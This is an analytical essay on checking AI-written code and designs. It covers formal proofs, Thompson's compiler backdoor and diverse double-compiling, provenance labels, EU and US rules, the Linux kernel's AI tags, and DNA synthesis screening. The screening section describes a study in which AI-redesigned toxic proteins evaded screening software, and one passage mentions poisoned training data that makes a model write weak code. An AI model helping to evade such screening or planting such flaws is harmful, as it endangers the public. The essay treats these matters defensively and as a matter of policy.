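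Each proof shows that the test program exits normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in their own code). The proofs apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux. They don't cover library code that the test program never runs.

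OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. If the checker works, no one has to read the proofs, which would be impossible at that length. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

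The usual comparison is with seL4, the core of a high-security operating system. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Comparing that with a few weeks exaggerates the progress, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification describes, a much stronger property than not crashing. But Claude also proved something of the stronger kind, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib follows its published standard. Such proofs do take less work than before, though nobody can yet fairly estimate how much less.

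For the pump, the choice of which property to prove matters more than the effort of proving it. The seL4 team averaged about 435 lines per person-year, and at that rate a 20-line routine would take one person a little over two weeks. But the original dose-limit routine would pass a no-crash proof, because comparing 60 with 100 doesn't cause a crash. The 64-megabyte bound would hardly matter, since a nurse's entry takes up a few bytes, but the restriction to a single thread could matter a great deal if the pump's software handles the keypad, alarms and motor at the same time.

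### What a proof leaves out

An incomplete specification is the most serious limit. Tolmach and Klaus write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work moves to specifying and modeling the software. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells such services, so it has an interest in this view, but the pump example supports it.

Seemann cites the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999, as an example of an expensive bug, at $327.6 million. One program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds, and another read the numbers as newton-seconds. Because the interface specification explicitly required newton-seconds, an attempt to prove that the first program met it would have failed and exposed the mistake.

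A proof may also describe a model of the software rather than the software itself. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean, a language for checkable proofs. They tested each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs and then proved theorems about the copy. The work covers 4,071 functions and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. But if a copy differs from the original on an untested input, the theorem may not hold for the real function.

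Proven code can also depend on unproven software around it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program with Lean proofs. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need. The dose-limit routine similarly depends on the rest of the firmware to call it before every rate change and not to overwrite its table of limits. The numbers in that table must also be medically correct, which no theorem about the code can establish.

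The dose property doesn't cover timing or hardware either. The routine could give the right answer half a second after the motor has started. A stray particle could flip a bit in the stored limit, or a worn valve could let through more of the drug than the firmware specified. Safety engineers would still want a physical flow sensor and a way to stop the pump.

A proof also stops applying when the code changes. Even a new compiler setting can produce different instructions, which a proof about the old compiled program would not cover. Reworking a proof after a small change used to be expensive, but models may now do it cheaply. Proof-carrying code suits this problem well, because the maker could send a new proof with every update and the pump could install only updates whose proofs passed.

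Changes to the system around the code are harder to detect. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself after software reused unchanged from Ariane 4 failed to convert a number too large for 16 bits. Engineers had left that conversion unprotected because the number could not grow so large on Ariane 4's flight path. A pump maker that reuses a proven routine must likewise check that every assumption behind the proof holds for the new pump.

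Finally, the checker may be wrong. Faisal reports that Claude found more than 100 flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the operating system. Claude also found a five-line Rust program that could read memory after the computer had released it, even though the program used only the part of the language that is supposed to prevent this. Rust's compiler had accepted such programs for more than seven years. Both the verifier and the compiler need complicated software to analyze the code themselves. Necula's checker has less to do because the code's author supplies the proof, which is a good reason to prefer small checkers.

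### When the compiler is the problem

Even a perfect review of source code can miss a flaw that the compiler adds. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers normally use an existing compiler to compile its next version. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. The first inserted a backdoor whenever the compiler processed the Unix login program. The second recognized the compiler's own source code and inserted both additions into the new version. An attacker could then delete the additions from the source, and each new compiler would still contain them.

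David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, developed a reply called diverse double-compiling. An investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave as the source describes, although its machine code will probably differ from the suspect compiler's. The investigator then uses the new compiler to compile the same source. If the suspect compiler came from that source, the result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit.

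A match is strong evidence that the compiled program corresponds to its source, unless the second compiler contains a corresponding trap. Two compilers written by the same AI model might therefore be a poor choice. The method also requires compilers that always produce the same output from the same input, and an exact build record for the suspect compiler. A match does not show that the source itself is safe.

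Another answer is to prove properties of the compiled program directly, as Anthropic and Theorem did. Leip (2026) describes a similar project for the processors in most PCs in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, and points out that the approach does not require a bug-free compiler. If a compiler removed the dose limit, the proof would fail. Such proofs also help against deliberately planted flaws, because they cover rare inputs that testers are unlikely to try. Keles welcomes the approach but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, since people must still trust the mathematical descriptions of the processor and operating system. The proof checker is also a compiled program, so its users might want to apply Wheeler's method to the compiler that built it.

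### Releasing code that nobody has read

Robert C. Martin started an argument about whether tests and proofs can replace human readers when he decided to stop reading his agents' code. Seemann sees no inherent barrier to releasing software without human readers. On this view, the process only has to be better than human programming, as people often argue about self-driving cars. Seemann also warns that programmers may not notice which tests are missing, and that a court would probably hold whoever approved the release responsible.

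Others want to rely more on proofs. Kleppmann would choose AI-written code with a proof over handwritten code. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype from GitHub Next and Microsoft Research that moves human review to an earlier stage. A team agrees on what the software should do, an agent writes the code and a proof, and a checker called Verus verifies the proof. Tests cover whatever the team cannot prove.

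Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, reported that a couple of short prompts had led a model to formalize some of the company's software and propose 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus argue that such a run finds real bugs but doesn't establish that the code is correct. Their position falls between those of readers who concluded that anyone could now verify software with a prompt and those who dismissed the whole effort. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved and everything they still have to trust.

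There is a fairly strong case for leaving the code of the dose-limit routine unread. Someone who knows how nurses enter doses could write the two requirements in a few lines, and a proof that the compiled routine meets them would be better evidence than an engineer's reading of it. Duties on the model's developer would then add little for that routine, but they would still matter for any other part of the firmware that lacks a complete specification.

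## Provenance: tracing code back to the model that wrote it

Some flaws are found only after the code is in use, and someone then has to find every product that contains them. The model's developer has no list of those products, but provenance records could help build one. A provenance record shows where an artifact came from, what made it and what people changed afterward.

### What a provenance record contains

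Programmers already keep much of this information. Most use version control software such as Git, which stores each change as a *commit* with an author, a date and a short message. A label in the message can name an AI tool. The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, asked contributors for such labels during much of 2026. The project's *AI Coding Assistants* originally called for the words "Assisted-by", the tool's name, the model's version and any specialized analysis tools.

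A signed build record connects a commit label, which describes source code, to the compiled firmware that a hospital receives. The best-known scheme for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), from the Open Source Security Foundation. The build service compiles the code and records which commit it used, which instructions it followed and the hash of the result. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. SLSA's lowest build level requires only that a record exist. The next level requires a hosted service to sign the record with a cryptographic key, so readers can detect tampering. The third requires the service to keep that key away from the programmers whose code it compiles.

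A software bill of materials lists a product's components, such as libraries, with their versions. When researchers find a flaw in a library, a company with accurate lists can see within minutes which of its products contain that library. An AI bill of materials adds any models inside the product and the data used to train them. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both support such entries.

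An ordinary bill of materials for the pump would omit the dose-limit routine, because the routine is part of the maker's own code and not a separate component. An AI bill of materials would be empty because the pump contains no model. The build record would identify the right commit, but only the commit label would name the model the engineer used to produce the code.

A fuller record for the routine might look like this, with invented entries:

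| Entry | Example | Where the pump maker keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| File | dose_limit.c, 20 lines | Commit |
| Model | ExampleModel 4.1, through a coding assistant | Commit label |
| Request | Full text, with the table of drug limits | Project archive, linked from the commit |
| Later changes | Engineer renamed two variables | Commit history |
| Reviewer | Second engineer, June 4, 2027 | Review log |
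| Requirement | Block any rate above the drug's limit | Requirements database |
| Compiler | Name, version and settings | Signed build record |
| Result | Firmware 2.3, with its hash | Signed build record |

The request is the most useful entry for explaining the unit error, because it shows that the engineer never mentioned milligrams per hour. The pump maker should store its own copy, since the developer may have deleted its logs by the time anyone asks.

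A signed record can still be false. If the engineer copies the routine from a chat window and leaves out the label, the build service will sign the record anyway. The signature will be valid, but the record will make the routine look like the engineer's own work.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks. It exempts devices covered by EU medical device law, so it does not apply to the infusion pump. It would apply to a networked pump that adds chlorine to drinking water, even if that pump ran almost the same routine.

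The European Union's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024) requires the chlorine pump's maker to take due care with components from other parties, including free open-source software. The maker might check whether a library receives regular security updates, look it up in a public vulnerability database, or test it. If the maker finds a vulnerability in a component, it must fix the problem and tell whoever produces or maintains the component. If it has written a fix, it must also share the code or documentation with them.

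The maker must handle vulnerabilities for a support period that reflects how long people will use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. If, during that period, the maker has reason to believe that the pump breaks the Act's security requirements, the maker must correct, withdraw or recall it.

These duties suit a library much better than a routine that a model wrote for an engineer. A library has a maintainer who can warn its other users. Nobody outside the company maintains the routine, so the duty to report upstream probably wouldn't require the pump maker to tell the model's developer anything.

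The Act's bill of materials has the same gap. It must cover at least the product's top-level components, and authorities can request these bills to assess how heavily the EU depends on particular software. They could show that 40 manufacturers use the same library, but not that 40 got their code from the same model.

Most of these duties apply from December 11, 2027, but reporting began earlier. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the platform that receives the reports. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days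 after a fix becomes available.

The reporting duty also covers products sold before it began and continues after support ends, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Manufacturers must report the problems they learn of in old products, but they don't have to search for them. Open-source projects have more time. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that the European Commission's published answers give the kernel until December 2027.

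A chlorine overdose caused by an operator's typing mistake would not normally trigger a report, because no attacker exploited anything. The Act covers security, and a unit error becomes a security problem only if someone can use it deliberately.

### Whether the AI Act requires a mark in code

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognize it as artificial. This duty probably does not cover the coding assistant, even though code is a kind of text.

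According to *Part 1* (2026), a summary by the law firm William Fry, the Commission's draft guidelines treated source code as technical output that doesn't mislead people the way a fake photograph can. The firm thinks the exclusion covers comments inside the code but not a manual or explanation that the same assistant writes separately, and it warns providers not to assume a blanket exemption. The Commission replaced the draft with final guidelines on July 20 (Faegre Drinker, 2026), and neither version binds a court.

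The European Commission's final guidelines (2026) do apply another part of Article 50 to coding agents, which must tell people that they are dealing with AI. An agent should also identify itself at key steps, such as when it asks for authorization or reports its results. Tools that only complete a line of code are exempt. These disclosures tell the engineer something they already know, and they leave no record in the firmware for an inspector to find ten years later.

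Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output. A voluntary code of practice, which DLA Piper (2026) dates to June 10, shows providers how to comply. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (PubAffairs Bruxelles) reproduces an announcement about deepfakes, chatbots and text on matters of public interest, all cases where the public might be deceived.

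Even if the duty covered code, a mark might not last. One way to mark text is to make the model slightly favor certain words when several would work, which leaves a statistical pattern. A 20-line routine offers few such choices, and compiling it removes most of that pattern. The Commission encourages developers to build marking into the model, but that would not solve this problem.

### Why the Linux kernel dropped its labels

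The Linux kernel project tried labels and dropped them within a year. Its maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, agreed at a meeting in late 2025 that contributors should disclose their AI tools. The rule shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

By July some developers wanted to remove the label. Jeff Layton, whom Pinchart (2026) answered on the project's mailing list, argued that many contributors ignored the rule, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained why the project wanted the information. Kroah-Hartman wanted to keep the label so that reviewers would know to read a change differently. Theodore Ts'o, quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026), raised the practical difficulty that some developers use unreleased models whose names may be secret.

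The compromise was to shorten the label to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet (2026) circulated the change and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already deleting the labels before accepting code. The shorter label still helped reviewers, but it was far less useful for a recall because it no longer identified the model.

In October the maintainers agreed to drop the label. Of 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle, 1,884 carried it, or about 10%, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models. His guess is about people rather than changes, so the two figures don't give a compliance rate, but they suggest that most AI-assisted changes had no label. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash. The rule also couldn't be enforced,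 because a contributor who left out the label could deny using AI, as Vlastimil Babka pointed out in an exchange with Stoakes (2026) and others.

Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the decision on the principle that developers must understand their code, whatever tools they use. The Linux kernel's guidance no longer mentions the label, but a human must still review AI-generated code, sign for it and take full responsibility. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a change. The contributor can explain that in the cover letter, a message that accompanies a set of changes but doesn't normally become part of the code's history.

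LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, rightly objects that nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI introduced a serious defect. It also raises a copyright problem. Copyright protects only the human contribution to a work, so the US Copyright Office expects applicants to identify the parts that AI generated. Without labels on AI-generated code, LPAR argues, nobody could enforce the kernel's license, which requires companies that distribute modified versions to share their source code. This goes too far, because the kernel contains decades of code that people wrote before language models existed.

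### Projects that ban AI-written code

Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions. Posch gives no count, and "most" may be too strong, but the reasons are familiar: large volumes of poor code, copyright and licensing. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-assisted contributions in April 2024 over copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, followed in 2025, mainly because its maintainers doubted that contributors could certify their right to submit code of unknown origin.

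A ban on AI-written changes reduces their number but may make the remaining ones harder to find, because anyone who still uses a model has a reason to hide it. Under a labeling rule, an honest contributor can use a model and say so.

Companies have more control than volunteer projects. The pump maker can require its engineers to use one approved assistant and set it to write the label automatically. In the discussion of the shorter label, Konstantin Ryabitsev said he had easily taught an agent to record whether it had helped with design, code or tests. The kernel's 10% is therefore a poor guide to what a medical device company could achieve, though it is a reason for caution about any open-source code in the firmware.

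### Detecting AI-written code without labels

Detectors are designed to recognize a model's style in unlabeled code. Hyunjae Suh and colleagues tested existing detectors in a study presented in 2025 and found that all performed too poorly for practical use. Their own best detector reached an F1 score of about 83%. F1 combines the share of AI-written code that a detector flags with the share of flagged code that is AI-written, and a perfect score is 100%. The study used models available by 2024, so it doesn't show how well detectors recognize code from current models.

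A detector with roughly that accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it flags 83% of AI-written functions and 17% of human-written ones. In a project with 100 AI-written functions and 900 human-written ones, it would flag 83 AI-written functions and 153 human-written ones, so about two in three alarms would be wrong. If half of the functions were AI-written, about five in six alarms would be right, but the maker could then reasonably assume that AI had helped throughout.

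A detector that reads source code also can't help an inspector who has only the firmware. And for a recall, the inspector needs to know which model wrote a routine, not just that some AI did. Researchers who study AI-written code at scale often avoid detectors for such reasons. Mao et al. and Liu et al. both relied on developers to credit the AI themselves, so they missed any AI-written code that developers didn't credit.

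### Finding every copy of a flaw

Suppose 10,000 projects contain code from one model, and its developer discovers that the model repeatedly wrote the same flaw, which is in 2% of the projects, or 200. If 30% of all the projects kept labels naming the model, engineers could use the labels to find 3,000 projects, of which 60 have the flaw. They would have to check 50 projects for each flawed one they found, and they would miss the other 140 flawed projects.

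They could instead scan the code for the flaw itself. The table compares the two methods, assuming the scanner wrongly flags 1% of sound projects. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Method | Projects to check | Flawed projects found |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in 30% of projects | 3,000 | 60 |
| Labels in 10% of projects, as in the kernel | 1,000 | 20 |
| Scanner that finds 80% of the flaws | 258 | 160 |
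| Scanner that finds 20% of the flaws | 138 | 40 |
| Labels in 30% of projects plus the better scanner | 3,181 | 172 |

The better scanner finds far more flaws than the labels do, with less than a tenth of the work. Adding the labels catches another 12 flawed projects but requires engineers to check 2,923 more projects. That might be worthwhile for infusion pump software but not for video games.

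Scanning finds more flaws than labels when

a × s > l

where a is the share of projects whose code the scanner can reach, s is the share of flaws it recognizes, and l is the share of projects with labels. An outsider can scan only public code. If 35% of the projects were public, the better scanner would find 28% of the flaws, or 56, slightly fewer than the labels would. This assumes that private companies check their own labels, and a company that does so could also run the scanner. The developer's warning should therefore include both the model's version and a test for the flaw.

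A scanner is well suited to finding a buffer overflow or an insecure template repeated almost word for word, but not the pump's missing unit conversion, because the faulty comparison looks like any other. A language model could do better, particularly if asked a narrow question, such as whether a function compares a dose with a limit in a different unit. The kernel project is already moving in this direction. Posch reports that it runs several frontier models on each proposed change, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it.

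Provenance labels are most valuable when nobody knows what the flaw looks like. Suppose a developer finds that an attacker tampered with a model's training data, which may have led the model to write code with weaknesses. A scanner would have no pattern to look for yet, but a medical pump maker with good records could list every routine the model wrote that year and review the ones that affect dosing first.

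This works only if the label names the model. If five equally popular models had each contributed code to 10,000 different projects, labels reading only "LLM" would leave engineers with 15,000 projects to check instead of 3,000, or 250 for each of the same 60 flaws.

### Whether origin matters

A stronger version of Torvalds's argument is that a routine's safety depends on what it does in the pump, whoever wrote it. A label could even do harm if reviewers relaxed whenever it was missing. The argument is largely right for deciding whether to accept a piece of code, since a proof or a thorough test is better evidence than any label. Kroah-Hartman's case for telling reviewers that a model helped has weakened, because he now supports removing the label and reviewers can assume that a model helped with most changes.

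But people make other decisions about code besides whether to accept it. Suppose a medical regulator receives reports of overdoses involving pumps from five manufacturers, and each looks like an isolated mistake in converting units. If all five companies' records show that the same model wrote the code, the regulator has a reason to ask the model's developer about unit conversions and to warn other manufacturers. The shared origin doesn't prove a shared cause, since human programmers often make unit errors too.

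In court, provenance records matter mainly to a pump maker that wants to recover part of the compensation from the company behind the coding assistant. A label would prove only that the assistant took part. To show that the error was in the code when it arrived, the maker would also need the request, the code the assistant returned and a record of later edits.

Those records could also hurt the company that keeps them. If the engineer's request named both units and the assistant ignored one, the record supports the pump maker's claim. In the original example, the request left out the unit, so the record would show that the mistake began with the pump maker. A company that could choose afterward would keep only the records that helped it, so the software should save the request and the answer automatically when the engineer accepts the code.

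## Checks on designs before they are built: DNA orders and engineering plans

Provenance records help once a flawed artifact is in use. Some artifacts can be checked earlier, because the design for a gene or a bridge does nothing until somebody makes the DNA or builds the bridge. The law can require a check before then, and the check works the same way whether the design came from a frontier model, a small model or a person.

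### How companies screen DNA orders

DNA carries biological instructions in the order of four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides. A researcher can send a company a sequence of these units as text and receive the physical DNA, which biologists use to develop medicines, vaccines and crops. The same service could supply the gene for a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes synthesis, the step in which the company makes the DNA, as a choke point because it turns a digital design into something physical.

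A company that screens DNA orders uses software to compare each sequence with others linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and its staff confirm who the customer is and why they want the DNA. If the software flags an order, the company can ask for an explanation, refuse the order or tell the authorities. It needs both checks because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a sequence that would be alarming from an unknown buyer.

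Screening of DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. Scientists made poliovirus chemically in 2002, and private companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen orders, but it relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. A May 2025 executive order told agencies to revise or replace that framework.

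### The rules in the US, UK and EU

The replacement came on November 5, 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, sets out the main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with approved software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will approve the software and test it with simulated attacks. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years, and the government will publish a list of qualifying suppliers.

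The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine may run only jobs that approved screening software has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

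The UK has only voluntary guidance. The government's 2024 *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* addresses everyone who buys or supplies synthetic DNA in the country. Ministers were considering legislation in August 2026, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

The European Commission proposed binding rules on December 16, 2025, as part of the European Biotech Act (Amand-Eeckhout 2026, *European biotech act*). Under the proposal's recitals, in the copy published by the Council of the EU, suppliers of listed products would have to verify a customer's legitimate need, report suspicious transactions and keep records of them for three years. Universities and researchers who pass on these products would have the same duties, except when sharing with colleagues in the same organization. Benchtop machines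 would need built-in screening, and the general public could not buy the listed products. Full negotiations on the regulation had not begun when Arthur Cox's *Bridging the Gap* described its progress after June 2026.

| | Status in December 2026 | Whom the rules cover | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Binding as a condition of funding, in stages until October 2027 | Federally funded life sciences researchers and their suppliers | Privately funded buyers |
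| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance | All buyers and suppliers, without obligation | No penalty |
| European Union | Proposal, with differing national rules meanwhile | Anyone who supplies the listed products | Not yet law |

### Gaps in coverage

The American policy is an improvement because it replaces a supplier's own assurance with a test by someone else. But it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the policy by 王 (2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out another gap, which is that owners of older benchtop machines do not have to replace them. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts in the same report that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

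Partial coverage is a bigger problem for DNA than for ordinary coding errors. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects. By 2030 they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those passed the test, the share providing a reliable check would be

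0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

That would leave 28% of suppliers without one. A review that caught 72% of unit errors would prevent most of the resulting overdoses, because people make those errors by accident. But a person planning an attack might deliberately seek out one of the remaining suppliers, so the Sentinel Bio team also wants rules that leave such a person unsure which suppliers would fill an order.

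Congress could close the domestic gap. The proposed Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers, with audits and simulated attacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in placing the duty on another industry, but the letter is more persuasive because leaders of American DNA manufacturers, which would bear the cost, also signed it.

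That cost seems modest. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite an analysis for the UK that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect broadly similar results in the US. The estimate is necessarily rough because it depends on how likely an attack is. Free screening software is firmer evidence that small suppliers could comply.

A national law would still not cover foreign DNA suppliers that sell only abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could spread anyway, because foreign companies want access to the American market.

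### The study of AI-redesigned proteins

Screening software has to recognize hazards, but AI can now design proteins that nobody has seen before. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in October, tested whether the software could detect such proteins. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, used openly available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern on a computer, producing more than 70,000 variants. It then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs of the kind that DNA suppliers use.

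The programs could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences, and thousands passed without a warning. The researchers then worked with the software's makers on updates, after which the programs detected, on average, about 97% of the variants the team judged most likely to work like the original protein. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

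The result is partly encouraging because updating a few screening programs improved the check on designs from every model, including those whose developers would never have cooperated. Getting the same protection by changing the protein design tools would have required changing every one, including the copies of open tools that people already had.

But the 97% figure applies to variants of known proteins. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said a harder task for the future is predicting whether an entirely new protein would be dangerous. The Sentinel Bio team warns that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further updates. Screening therefore needs continual testing, and NIST's new duties will do little good unless Congress funds them.

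### The engineer's seal and the building permit

An older check applies to building plans. In the United States, state laws generally require a licensed professional engineer to seal the structural plans for a large building. The seal is a stamp with the engineer's name and license number. An engineer who applies it accepts responsibility for the design and confirms that they either prepared the plans or were in "responsible charge" of them, meaning they directly controlled and personally supervised the work.

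The local building department then compares the plans with the building code before it issues a permit, and inspectors visit the site during construction. These checks give someone else a chance to find a mistake, but the engineer usually remains responsible. A permit does not excuse a violation of the code, and many public authorities have protection against lawsuits over a careless review.

In 1981, two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The case shows how the seal works when the mistake began with somebody else. The original design hung both walkways from the same long steel rods. The steel fabricator proposed using two sets of shorter rods, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, which had been too weak even in the original design. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's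 drawings without checking the connections. Missouri later revoked the licenses of the two engineers responsible, and the fabricator's role in suggesting the change did not excuse them.

Professional bodies have applied the same principle to designs made by AI models. In Case 24-02, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered an engineer who used an AI drafting tool for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer gave the plans only a cursory review, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board found that the engineer had acted unethically by sealing the plans without adequate review, but it did not object to the tool itself. In its 2024 policy statement *Artificial Intelligence and Engineering Responsibility*, the American Society of Civil Engineers similarly held that AI cannot be accountable and cannot replace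 a licensed engineer's judgment.

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, whose members include building surveyors, has gone further on record-keeping. Its standard, published in September 2025 and effective from March 2026, requires members to record in writing whether they consider important AI outputs reliable. This record is a useful addition to a seal because it shows whether the professional thought about reliability at the time.

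A seal gives engineers a strong reason to check a design but no extra time to do it, and AI could make this weakness worse. As with code review, an engineer who suddenly has far more to check may be tempted to approve designs without checking them properly, as the firm in Kansas City did. Licensing boards already prohibit engineers from sealing plans without real supervision, but they usually learn of violations only after a complaint or an accident.

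The infusion pump would not need a seal. Many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, so the engineer who requested the dose-limit routine may have no license to lose. Few software engineers have one anyway. The organization that runs the American licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 because few people took it.

### What a checkpoint needs

DNA screening and plan review work for similar reasons, and most of those reasons are missing for software.

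| Condition | DNA orders | Building plans | Software in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few makers | Mostly specialized companies, plus benchtop machines | Many builders, but each needs a permit for a fixed site | Anyone with a computer |
| Recognizable hazard | Good for known sequences, weaker for new designs | Good, because codes specify loads and safety margins | Depends on the product |
| Time to check | Before the DNA is made and shipped | Usually weeks or months | Often none |
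| Penalty for skipping the check | Loss of federal funding in the US, but nothing for private buyers | No permit, and possible loss of a license | Usually none |

The number of makers matters most. A regulator can inspect a modest number of DNA suppliers, and a builder would struggle to hide an office tower from the city. But a programmer can compile code at home with free software and send it to a million people the same day. A rule that compilers must refuse dangerous code would fail on the second condition as well, because the pump's code compiles despite its unit error.

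Time is nearly as important. Waiting two days for DNA is a nuisance, but waiting two days for every software change would delay urgent security fixes. A building department can assume that the tower it approved is the one that will stand for decades. Software changes after approval, so one check at the start is not enough.

The pump is an exception because medical device law requires a review of the finished device before sale, and the maker risks losing the right to sell it. This check has the advantages of a building permit, since the makers are identifiable and dose errors are a known hazard, but it does not guarantee that anyone outside the company will read the dose-limit routine. Reviewers rely largely on the maker's risk analysis and test results, so they could miss the unit error if the maker did.

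A device can also run its own check, as the benchtop synthesizer does when it rejects unauthorized jobs. Many processors can reject firmware that lacks the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. The pump maker could require a named engineer to approve each signature after seeing the test results or a proof that the code keeps to the dose limit. Like an engineer's seal, the signature would show who accepted responsibility, though not that the code was correct. This requirement would suit pumps, brakes and aircraft controls, but would be excessive for most other software.

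### Adding safeguards to the model

Gaps in a checkpoint are an argument for safeguards in the model too. If some suppliers do not screen and some machines have no built-in check, the last reliable chance to stop a dangerous design may be when someone asks a model for it. Screening software also has particular trouble with new designs, which the most capable biological models may produce. A developer could refuse certain requests, limit the most powerful tools to verified researchers, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. Laws on frontier developers already require them to assess whether their models could help with a biological weapon.

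Those laws may miss specialized models that learn from biological sequences. Under the recitals of the EU's proposed Biotech Act, an advisory group would watch such models and alert the Commission if one that the AI Act does not cover poses a systemic biological risk. That is a sensible first step, although an alert would not itself oblige a developer to do anything.

AI models could also help with these checks by marking the designs they generate. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* reports that Google DeepMind has developed SynthID Bio, a method for placing a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function. A DNA supplier that found the mark would know where the design came from. But the method is still a proof of concept, and a missing mark would not rule out an AI-generated design, because many tools will not add one.

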